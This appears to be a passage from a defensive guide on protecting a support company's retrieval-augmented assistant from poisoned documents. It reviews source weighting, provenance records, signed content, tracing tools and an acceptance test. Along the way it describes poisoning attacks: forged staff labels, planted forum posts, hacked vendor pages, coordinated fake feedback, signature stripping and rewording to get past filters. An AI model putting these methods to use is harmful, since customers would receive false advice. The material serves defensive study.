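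Trail of Bits rated this finding low, perhaps because the comments stay visible on GitHub, where someone may notice them. It would be more serious for a company that gave vendor staff a higher tier on the forum. The auditors report that a code change fixed the problem, but the change's title on GitHub, "Regex update to avoid over-redaction of GitHub issues", mentions only the first bug. To check the fix, anyone who reuses the code should post a comment that imitates the labels and look at what the database stores.

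The support company can avoid both bugs by storing each post as a separate document with its own record. It also has to stop a post from imitating the boundary between passages in the prompt, for example by marking boundaries with a random string that changes with every question. A forged staff name inside a post may still influence the model's answer, but it won't change the post's tier. Trail of Bits recommends testing every parsing step with real pages, unusual cases and simulated attacks.

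The other two findings don't involve poisoned documents. The database bug matters if a public assistant shares its database with an internal one, because a customer could retrieve private text. The rewording bug can increase costs but can't produce false answers.

### Ranking by similarity and source

With a tier on every passage, the assistant can rank by source as well as by similarity. The simplest way is to multiply the two:

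score = similarity × source weight

Suppose the company gives tier 1 a weight of 1, tier 2 a weight of 0.8 and tier 3 a weight of 0.5. A tier 3 forum post that copies the customer's question has a similarity of 0.90 and scores 0.45. Acme's manual, which is in tier 1, has a similarity of 0.70, so it scores 0.70 and ranks higher.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this method on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Ten of the documents made false or misleading medical claims, and all ten were labeled as either user-generated or AI-generated. For each of ten questions, the system found the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the best five.

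| Measure, averaged over ten questions | Similarity only | With source weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five that was relevant | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Share of the top five that was false | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The second row is the relevant one for poisoning. Across the ten questions, false documents filled 16 of the 50 places without the weights and 14 with them. Their number fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. Every question still had at least one false document in its top five, so exposure, as a share of questions, did not fall.

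The improvement in relevance is also hard to interpret. The weights contain no information about a document's topic, so a gain of that size suggests most of the relevant documents happened to come from highly weighted sources. With only ten questions, the researchers ran no significance tests and describe the results as exploratory.

Weights can help a false document when the genuine documents ranked near it have even lower weights. In this scheme, a source of unknown type has a weight of 0.35. A false user-generated post with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.24, ahead of a genuine document of unknown type with a similarity of 0.65, which scores 0.23. The researchers suggest that the weights made results worse on two questions in a similar way, by lowering the scores of genuine documents from low-rated sources.

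The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of better sources, the weights were less effective at keeping them out. The support company's pipeline assigns tiers from the allowlist, so forum members can't give their posts a higher tier. However, someone who hacks a vendor's site can put false information on pages that already have the highest weight.

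### When the true answer comes from an untrusted source

A larger weight keeps out more false text, but can also hide true text from the same kind of source. Karunanidhi measured this in Aegis, an open-source memory store that adds a trust term to similarity instead of multiplying. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = a × similarity + b × trust

where trust is 0 for text from an untrusted channel and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Aegis shipped with a = 0.60 and b = 0.15. At those settings, an untrusted text outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than

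0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which a system answers from long records of past conversations. For each question, a language model wrote, in a single attempt, three short conversations that stated a false answer in the question's words. These 360 texts made up 1.2% of the memory. On average, their similarity to the question was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. This was well over the margin of 0.175, so the trust term made almost no difference. Raising b to 0.35 and lowering a to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544.

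Without an attack, the system answered 85% of the questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy in three other situations.

| What the memory contained | Trust term off | Shipped setting | Raised setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False texts, with everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False texts, plus many harmless untrusted texts that answered nothing | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
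| No false texts, but the true answers came through an untrusted channel | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% in the second row is inflated, because the raised setting also removed a lot of irrelevant text that would have distracted the model. In the last row, the system retrieved no text containing the answer for any of the 120 questions. It said that it didn't know in 96% of its responses, which is at least safer than inventing an answer.

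The collapse happens because trusted texts can outrank untrusted texts that are much more similar to the query. Under the raised setting, a true but untrusted text with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405, while a trusted text with a similarity of only 0.40 scores 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.425. A memory full of conversations on related subjects nearly always contains enough such trusted texts to fill every place.

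Multiplying can cause the same problem. With the support company's weights, a forum fix with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40, so ten manual passages with similarities above 0.40 would exclude it. In the earlier test of 200 questions, ten had correct answers only on the open domains. If the weights always excluded forum posts, the company would lose those ten answers and still pay to crawl the forum.

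These results come from one memory system and one embedding model. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes the system, which if anything makes the poor result for its shipped setting more believable. A real attacker might also do better by revising the false texts to improve their ranking, which nobody did here.

Karunanidhi concludes that a store should limit how many places untrusted text can take, instead of lowering its score, but has not tested this. The support company's joint cap of two passages for its three open domains is such a limit. A cap doesn't guarantee a place for a useful forum post, so the company should also reserve those two places for forum text when tiers 1 and 2 don't cover the question. Source weights can then decide the order within each group, where a badly chosen weight does less harm.

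### Weights learned from feedback

Hand-set weights are guesses, so some researchers have tried to learn them from users' judgments of answers. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes dRAG, a system that gives every source the same starting score. After each answer, dRAG estimates how much each retrieved document contributed. It adds that amount to the source's score if the answer was right and subtracts it if the answer was wrong.

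The researchers tested dRAG on six simulated sources that held the same documents, damaged to different degrees. With an 8-billion-parameter model and one of two methods for estimating contributions, accuracy rose from 37% without the scores to 47% with them, close to the 49% for undamaged sources. When each source held different documents, the gain was only three percentage points, because dRAG sometimes selected an irrelevant document from a reliable source. The support company's sources are more like this second case, since Acme's manual and the forum cover different problems.

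A source can build up a good score and later become unreliable. If a domain contributes 0.3 to each of 200 correct answers, its score rises by 60. If an intruder then takes over the site, that gain is cancelled only after users spot 200 wrong answers of the same weight.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score individual documents and spread the feedback to related ones. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that come from the same source, support each other or contradict each other. It then looks for trust scores between 0 and 1 that fit both the feedback and the links. For two documents with scores t₁ and t₂, it tries to keep these penalties small:

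- (t₁ − t₂)² if they support each other or share a source
- (t₁ + t₂ − 1)² if they contradict each other

With feedback on 30% of the documents, the share of true documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the dataset and retriever. The method still helped when 40% of the feedback was wrong. But part of the gain comes from the set-up. Two of the three datasets had no source information, so the researchers assigned true documents to one set of invented sources and false documents to another. In a test on those two datasets, removing the source links cut the share of true documents from 92% to 79%.

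The wrong feedback in that test was simulated noise, but an attacker would choose targets. Someone who had planted a false licence fix could ask about licence errors from 20 accounts, praise every answer that used the fix and report every answer that used Acme's manual. The second penalty would make this worse, because as the false fix's score approached 1, the system would push the contradicting manual's score towards 0. The same-source link would then lower the scores of Acme's other pages.

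dRAG protects its scores by having each source sign a summary of the question and the current scores, so that an update can be traced to a real query. The researchers also suggest marking each query as used, to stop anyone from submitting the same feedback twice. But a signature can't show that the user's verdict was honest. A cap on feedback per account would help, though it has the same weakness against fake accounts as a cap on posts. The support company should therefore use complaints to decide which sources to review first, and let only a reviewer change a tier.

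### What official guidance asks for

The main government guidance on recording data sources for AI is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the guidance on 22 May 2025 and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance's best practices are not binding. Much of the guidance concerns training data, but it also covers data used to operate AI systems.

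The agencies ask organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to log the path that data takes through the system. They recommend an append-only record in which each lasting change to a piece of data is a new entry, signed by whoever made it, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. They also ask operators to check that metadata is complete and consistent, and warn that an attacker who changes it puts the whole system at risk. At the support company, an intruder who changed one forum post's tier from 3 to 1 could get a false telephone number into answers without changing Acme's site.

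The company can build such a record by chaining hashes. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before it:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone changes an old entry, every later hash stops matching. An intruder with full control of the database could recalculate those hashes, so the company should sign the latest hash every day with a key stored on a different system and keep the signed copies there. To remove a passage, the company deletes its text from the knowledge base and adds an entry giving the reason. The agencies accept that operators may sometimes need to delete old material from an append-only database.

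The guidance on web-crawled data seems to contradict the case for an allowlist. The NSA and its partners call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommend relying on agreement between many websites. They also advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it until some trust infrastructure exists.

That advice suits a training dataset with millions of domains, which no team could review. A company with 40 sources can review each one and reserve the agreement rule for how-to questions. For telephone numbers, agreement across the open web could be misleading, because the Dark Sourcery scammers publish enough posts to make a false number look widely confirmed.

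### What signed content adds

A TLS certificate protects a page only while it travels from the server to the crawler. A signature on the content stays with the file, so the pipeline can check it later or on a copy from another site. The NSA and its partners recommend one form of this signing called content credentials, which are cryptographically protected metadata attached to a media file. This metadata can record who made the file, which tools were used and how it has been edited since.

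For the support company, signatures would help most against a hacked publisher. If Acme signs its PDF manual with a key kept off its web server, an intruder on that server can replace the file but can't sign the new version with Acme's key. The intruder could still sign it with a different key, so the allowlist entry should name the expected signer, and the provenance record should include the result of the signature check.

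The pipeline also has to refuse unsigned files from a publisher that normally signs them. Otherwise an attacker can get past the check by removing the signature. An intruder could also put back an old manual that has a genuine signature but lists a telephone number Acme has since withdrawn. To prevent this, the signed part of the file needs a version number or date, and the pipeline should reject anything older than the copy it already has.

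A valid signature doesn't make the content true, because a dishonest publisher can sign a false statement and an Acme employee can sign a manual with a mistake in it. In their guidance, the agencies make the same point about content credentials, which give context about a file's origin but can't show whether its claims are correct.

Signing also depends on publishers, and the company can't expect all 40 to do it. It could start by asking each of its 11 vendors for a small signed file with the vendor's current phone numbers, payment details and licence-reset instructions. The assistant could then answer the riskiest questions from those files alone, even if a vendor's website had been hacked.

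## Detecting, tracing and removing poisoned documents

Some false text, such as one altered sentence on a vendor's hacked page, will pass every check. The support company will often learn of it when a customer complains, days after the first wrong answer.

The company can find some cases sooner by testing its own assistant. Each night, a script can send the assistant the 200 common questions and check every phone number, link and payment instruction in the answers against a list that staff have confirmed with the vendors. The script will miss a false fix for a rare fault because the 200 questions don't cover that fault.

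### When someone reports a bad answer

Suppose a customer reports that the assistant told her to clear a licence error by deleting a folder, and that she lost her settings. The company should work in this order:

1. Save the question, the answer and the passages the model received.
2. Hide any passage that recommends deleting the folder. Staff can restore it later if it turns out to be genuine.
3. Identify the passage that caused the answer.
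4. Find everything else from the same account, page or domain.
5. Withdraw whatever the evidence covers.
6. Clear cached answers and summaries that used the withdrawn text.
7. Find the customers who received the false advice and correct it.
8. Repair the control that let the text in.

The first step is only possible if the assistant has kept logs. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the ranked passages with their identifiers, the full prompt, the passages included in it and their positions, and the answer. This takes no extra model calls. The log has to include the text of the passages, because the crawler may have since replaced the stored versions. At about 10 kilobytes per question, 1,000 questions a day fill less than a gigabyte in 90 days. The logs also contain whatever customers typed, so the company needs rules on who can read them and when to delete them.

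For the fifth step, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a paper on limiting exposure to poisoned text, recommends removing only as much as the evidence justifies, since removing more would discard good text. If an intruder has taken over a publisher's site, that means removing the whole source. If one crawl looks suspect, it means removing that batch. Removing a single passage is enough only when the problem is clearly confined to it, because otherwise related poison stays in the store.

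The same paper separates hiding a passage from deleting it. Hiding ends the exposure at once, but the text may stay in the index for a while, and in snapshots and exports after that. Restoring last week's backup would bring the poisoned passage back, so the company should keep a list of withdrawn sources and passages and apply it after every restore. The crawler should use the same list, or it will collect the forum post again on its next visit. Ask Astro's operators could not have completed the removal, because the system had no way to delete documents.

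Each cached answer or summary should include the identifiers of the passages it was based on, so that a script can trace and delete everything that depends on a withdrawn passage, including summaries of summaries. Staff should also search help articles and email templates, since a colleague may have pasted the assistant's answer into them.

To find affected customers, the company searches the log for every prompt that contained a withdrawn passage and every cached answer it sent. A text search of those answers will find a false telephone number, but a person or a language model has to read them to find a false fix, because the assistant words it differently each time.

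The provenance record usually shows which control to repair.

| What the investigation finds | What to correct |
|---|---|
| The final URL isn't on the allowlist | The URL check |
| The certificate result is missing | The certificate setting in the component that fetched the page |
| The domain's registration date is later than its approval | The domain recheck |
| A false forum post stayed online for weeks | The approval of that board |
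| A vendor's number changed and no reviewer saw it | The rule that compares versions |
| The stored text no longer matches its hash | Access to the database, because someone edited the store directly |

### Removing passages and asking again

The most direct way to find the responsible passage is to take passages out of the saved prompt and run the model again. Cui and Liu's method works down from whole passages to a few words:

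1. Find the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, blank out the answer and run the model. If the wrong answer disappears, stop.
2. Otherwise, blank out up to five whole passages in turn and keep the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Do the same with up to five sentences in that passage, then with up to 12 phrases.
4. Keep halving the best phrase to find the shortest text that still makes the difference.

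If the wrong answer persists, the method leaves those words blank and starts again, for up to three rounds. Cui and Liu want to avoid deleting a whole passage of good text because of one planted phrase. If an intruder has edited a page, the company would do better to restore the last version a reviewer approved, since the intruder may have changed other lines too.

If two planted passages both recommend deleting the folder, removing either one may not change the answer because the other remains. Removing passages one at a time can therefore miss both, so the company should also run the model on each passage alone.

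Answers also vary between runs. If a false number appears in one answer out of five and removing a passage has no effect on that rate, the number would still be missing from ten replays in a row 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). With twenty replays, this falls to about 1%.

### How RAGOrigin traces a wrong answer

Replaying the saved prompt finds only the passages that were in it. An attacker may have planted others that ranked just below, which move up once the company removes the first ones. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tracing system that looks further down the ranking. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the knowledge base, but no access to the internals of the model that answered.

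First, RAGOrigin ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and splits them into batches, each as large as a normal retrieval. The model answers the question from each batch alone, and another model judges whether the result matches the reported wrong answer. RAGOrigin stops when only half of the batches tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, with five texts per batch, if the first two batches reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin stops after 20 texts.

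It then gives each of those texts three scores:

- how similar its embedding is to the question's
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how probable the wrong answer is when that small model has only this text to work from

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them for each text. It then clusters the texts into two groups by average score and flags the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

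In the main tests, the researchers ran nine attacks on five question-answering datasets of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, planting five texts per question. They traced 100 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine texts and missed fewer than 1% of planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of questions. Results were similar on a combined store of 16.7 million texts. A version that examined only the five retrieved texts missed up to 80% of the planted ones.

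The false-accusation rate seems to cover only the texts that RAGOrigin examines, not the whole store. If it examines 20 texts and 15 are genuine, a 3% rate means it wrongly flags about one text in every two investigations. That is few enough for a person to check each flagged text before withdrawing it.

An earlier tracer, RAGForensics, asks a language model which texts support the wrong answer. It did nearly as well against false statements, but on Natural Questions it missed 61% to 80% of the texts planted to make the assistant refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues think instructions inside those texts misled the language model.

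Tracing one wrong answer with RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight A800 graphics processors. It cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the judging model, not including the hardware. The company could use cheaper hardware, since a scoring model with half a billion parameters was almost as accurate and an investigation can wait a few minutes.

RAGOrigin always divides the texts into two groups, so it will flag some as poisoned even when nobody has planted anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model itself. This check recognised 97% of wrong answers that occurred without an attack, but it doesn't deal with honest mistakes in the store. If Acme's manual is out of date, RAGOrigin may correctly trace the wrong answer to the manual, but only a person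 can tell whether the manual was poisoned or is simply outdated.

An attacker can also misuse the tracer by reporting a correct answer as wrong, so that the company removes the genuine passages behind it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend human review, but they did not test the tracer against dishonest reports.

### What the provenance record adds

Tracing starts from one question, so it can't find poison aimed at questions nobody has complained about. Searching the provenance record for other passages from the same source can find it. Suppose RAGOrigin flags two passages about licence errors, and both came from member 48213. A search for that account number finds 38 more passages, including false advice about backups that no customer has reported yet.

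The company should also search for the same link, telephone number or wording under other accounts, because the attacker may have several. The fetch times show when each passage arrived, so the company doesn't need to search answer logs from before then. But the record can't replace tracing, because all ten passages in a prompt have one, and it doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

### Looking for planted agreement before answering

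Chen and colleagues built a detector called TRACE that checks the retrieved texts before the model answers. It looks for words that recur across several texts and strongly influence the model. When an attacker plants five texts that all state the same false answer, the words of that answer fit both criteria.

In its first pass, TRACE measures how much each token (a word or part of a word) affects the model's probability of beginning its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five most influential tokens in each text, drops punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It treats a phrase as suspect if it appears in enough of the texts. In the second pass, TRACE measures how much each token affects the probability of the suspect phrase itself. If the same token has a strong effect in enough of the texts, TRACE raises an alert.

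The researchers tested TRACE with six small open models on three datasets, with five planted texts and five retrieved texts per question. With thresholds of four texts in the first pass and three in the second, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. A stricter setting cut false alarms to about 8%. A looser setting detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three of the models, taking about one second per question on two of them and nine seconds on the third.

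False alarms would outnumber real ones in practice. If 20 of 1,000 daily questions retrieve poison, the balanced setting catches about 18 of them but also flags about 127 of the other 980, so only about one alert in eight is real. Agreement among genuine sources can also trigger false alarms in TRACE. On 17 questions where at least three genuine texts supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

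TRACE is a poor fit for the support company. The company's cap lets one domain supply at most two of the ten passages, so an attacker with one domain can't make a phrase recur in three. A single-document attack such as AuthChain doesn't need that repetition, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't validated TRACE against such attacks. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of hosted models don't normally allow.

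### Screening passages at retrieval

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe a filter that sits between the retriever and the model and removes suspicious passages from each question's results. It has three layers:

1. A second embedding model turns the retrieved passages into new vectors. An algorithm sorts them into three clusters, and the filter keeps the largest.
2. The filter compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops any passage that nearly copies it.
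3. A language model answers the question from memory, then reads each passage separately. It drops a passage that clearly contradicts its own answer, unless the passage shows evidence of a real update. If the model is unsure, it keeps the passage.

The second layer works well against attackers who copy the question into their texts, as in the original PoisonedRAG attack. An attacker who knows about the filter can reword the question instead. In the tests, almost all the reworded texts still reached the top 50 results, and the second layer removed almost none of them. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Natural Questions, with 50 passages retrieved. The two rows come from slightly different set-ups.

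| Attack | No defence | Layers 1 and 2 | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the question | 67% | 3% | 9% |
| Rewords the question | 45% | 32% | 15% |

The third layer cut the reworded attack's success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It slightly worsened results against the simpler attack because it sometimes discarded genuine passages that didn't match what the model had learned in training.

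The third layer added 16 to 19 seconds per question. With only the first two, a whole answer took about 0.35 seconds. Most of the delay comes from judging passages one by one, so retrieving ten passages instead of 50 would probably shorten it. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest running the third layer only when the first two disagree. Customers would then face the full delay only on those questions, which made up 21% of one dataset.

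A delay that long rules out the third layer for live chat, telephone assistants and ordinary search. The delay hardly matters for overnight reports, email replies or drafts that staff will read before sending. The company could also screen the answers to its 200 common questions overnight.

However fast it ran, though, the third layer wouldn't help with many of the company's questions. It relies on what the model learned in training, so a model that wasn't trained on Acme's refund number can't detect a false one. When the researchers tried ten questions about events after the model's training, the third layer kept every passage. The layer is more useful for general technical facts, such as whether deleting a system folder is safe.

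The first layer also has drawbacks. It removed an average of about 17 of the 50 passages per question, and for an obscure fault these could include the only correct one. It also needs enough passages to form sensible clusters. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions. Results became stable only with ten or more passages, and the support company uses ten.

RAGuard, a lighter filter, does not ask a language model to judge each passage. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAGuard retrieves extra passages, compares how natural the two halves of each one look, and drops those with an unusual difference. RAGuard also drops passages that are unusually similar to the question, using a limit set from a random sample of the store. If the limit is set at the top 2.5%, about 2,500 passages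 in a store of 100,000 are above it. All ten retrieved passages would normally be among them, so the filter would drop them all. Operators who use this rule should set the limit from passages that the system retrieved for past questions.

### An acceptance test for the whole pipeline

Controls that work individually can still fail when combined, for example if a second downloader bypasses the certificate check. The company should test the whole pipeline on a private copy, using copies of the approved sites, so that no false content reaches a real forum or customer.

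Testers plant documents through every route an attacker could use. Each document contains a false but harmless detail, such as the colour of a reset button, and a unique code word. The code word lets testers find and delete every planted document afterwards and confirm that none has reached the live store.

| Route | What the testers do on the copy | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved site | Post a link to it on the forum | The crawler refuses the link |
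| Network path | Serve an approved page with a self-signed certificate | The pipeline stores nothing |
| Lapsed domain | Give a domain a new registration date in the test data | The pipeline suspends the source |
| Forum post that moderators remove | Add a post and delete it before the quarantine ends | The post never becomes retrievable |
| Forum posts that nobody notices | Leave 100 posts from 20 test accounts online | The caps hold, with at most two passages in any prompt |
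| Hacked vendor | Change a telephone number on one page and a sentence on another | A reviewer sees the number, but the sentence probably gets in |

Test documents have to go through the real splitting and ranking steps. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that many attacks weaken considerably when a second model reorders the retrieved passages, so a test that stops at the first search would exaggerate the danger. The paper also presents an attack designed to survive those steps, so testers should write some documents as fluent passages that still make sense after splitting, and not rely on copied questions alone.

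The testers then take four measurements:

- **Share admitted:** how many of the documents planted by each route become retrievable.
- **Exposure:** counted for the planted passages only.
- **Changed answers:** the share of exposed questions whose answers repeat the false detail.
- **Time to removal:** the time from when a planted passage becomes retrievable until no answer repeats it, including cached ones.

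For the last measurement, a tester should report a bad answer through the ordinary customer form without warning the staff who will handle it. The tester should then restore a backup and check that the planted text doesn't return. Testers also need to count the genuine pages that the pipeline rejects, because a pipeline that stores nothing would pass every other part of the test.

Measuring exposure requires a random sample of real questions, because questions chosen to match the planted documents would inflate the result. The sample also has to be large. If 4 of 200 questions retrieve a planted passage, the measured exposure is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.6% and 5%. With 20 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%.

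### Estimating the number of affected answers

Multiplying the last three measurements by the number of questions a day gives the blast radius as a number of wrong answers. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, 2% of them retrieve a poisoned passage, half of those answers change, and the company removes the poison after three days. Then

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 3 = 30

and 30 customers get a wrong answer. Because the calculation multiplies its terms, halving any one of them has the same effect.

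| Change | Calculation | Affected answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 3 | 30 |
| Halve exposure to 1% | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 3 | 15 |
| Halve the share of answers changed to 25% | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 3 | 15 |
| Halve the time to removal to 1.5 days | 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1.5 | 15 |
| Halve all three | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 1.5 | About 4 |

Halving the number of questions would also give 15, but the company doesn't want fewer customers. It can still reduce the questions on one risky topic, for instance by sending all refund questions to staff.

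The company should start with whichever term is easiest to halve, which is often the time to removal. Suppose the three days consist of 60 hours before anyone reports the problem and 12 hours of work to remove the text. Doing the work twice as fast saves only six hours, or 2.5 wrong answers. If the nightly test questions reveal the problem within 24 hours, the total falls to at most 36 hours and 15 wrong answers, without changing how the staff work.
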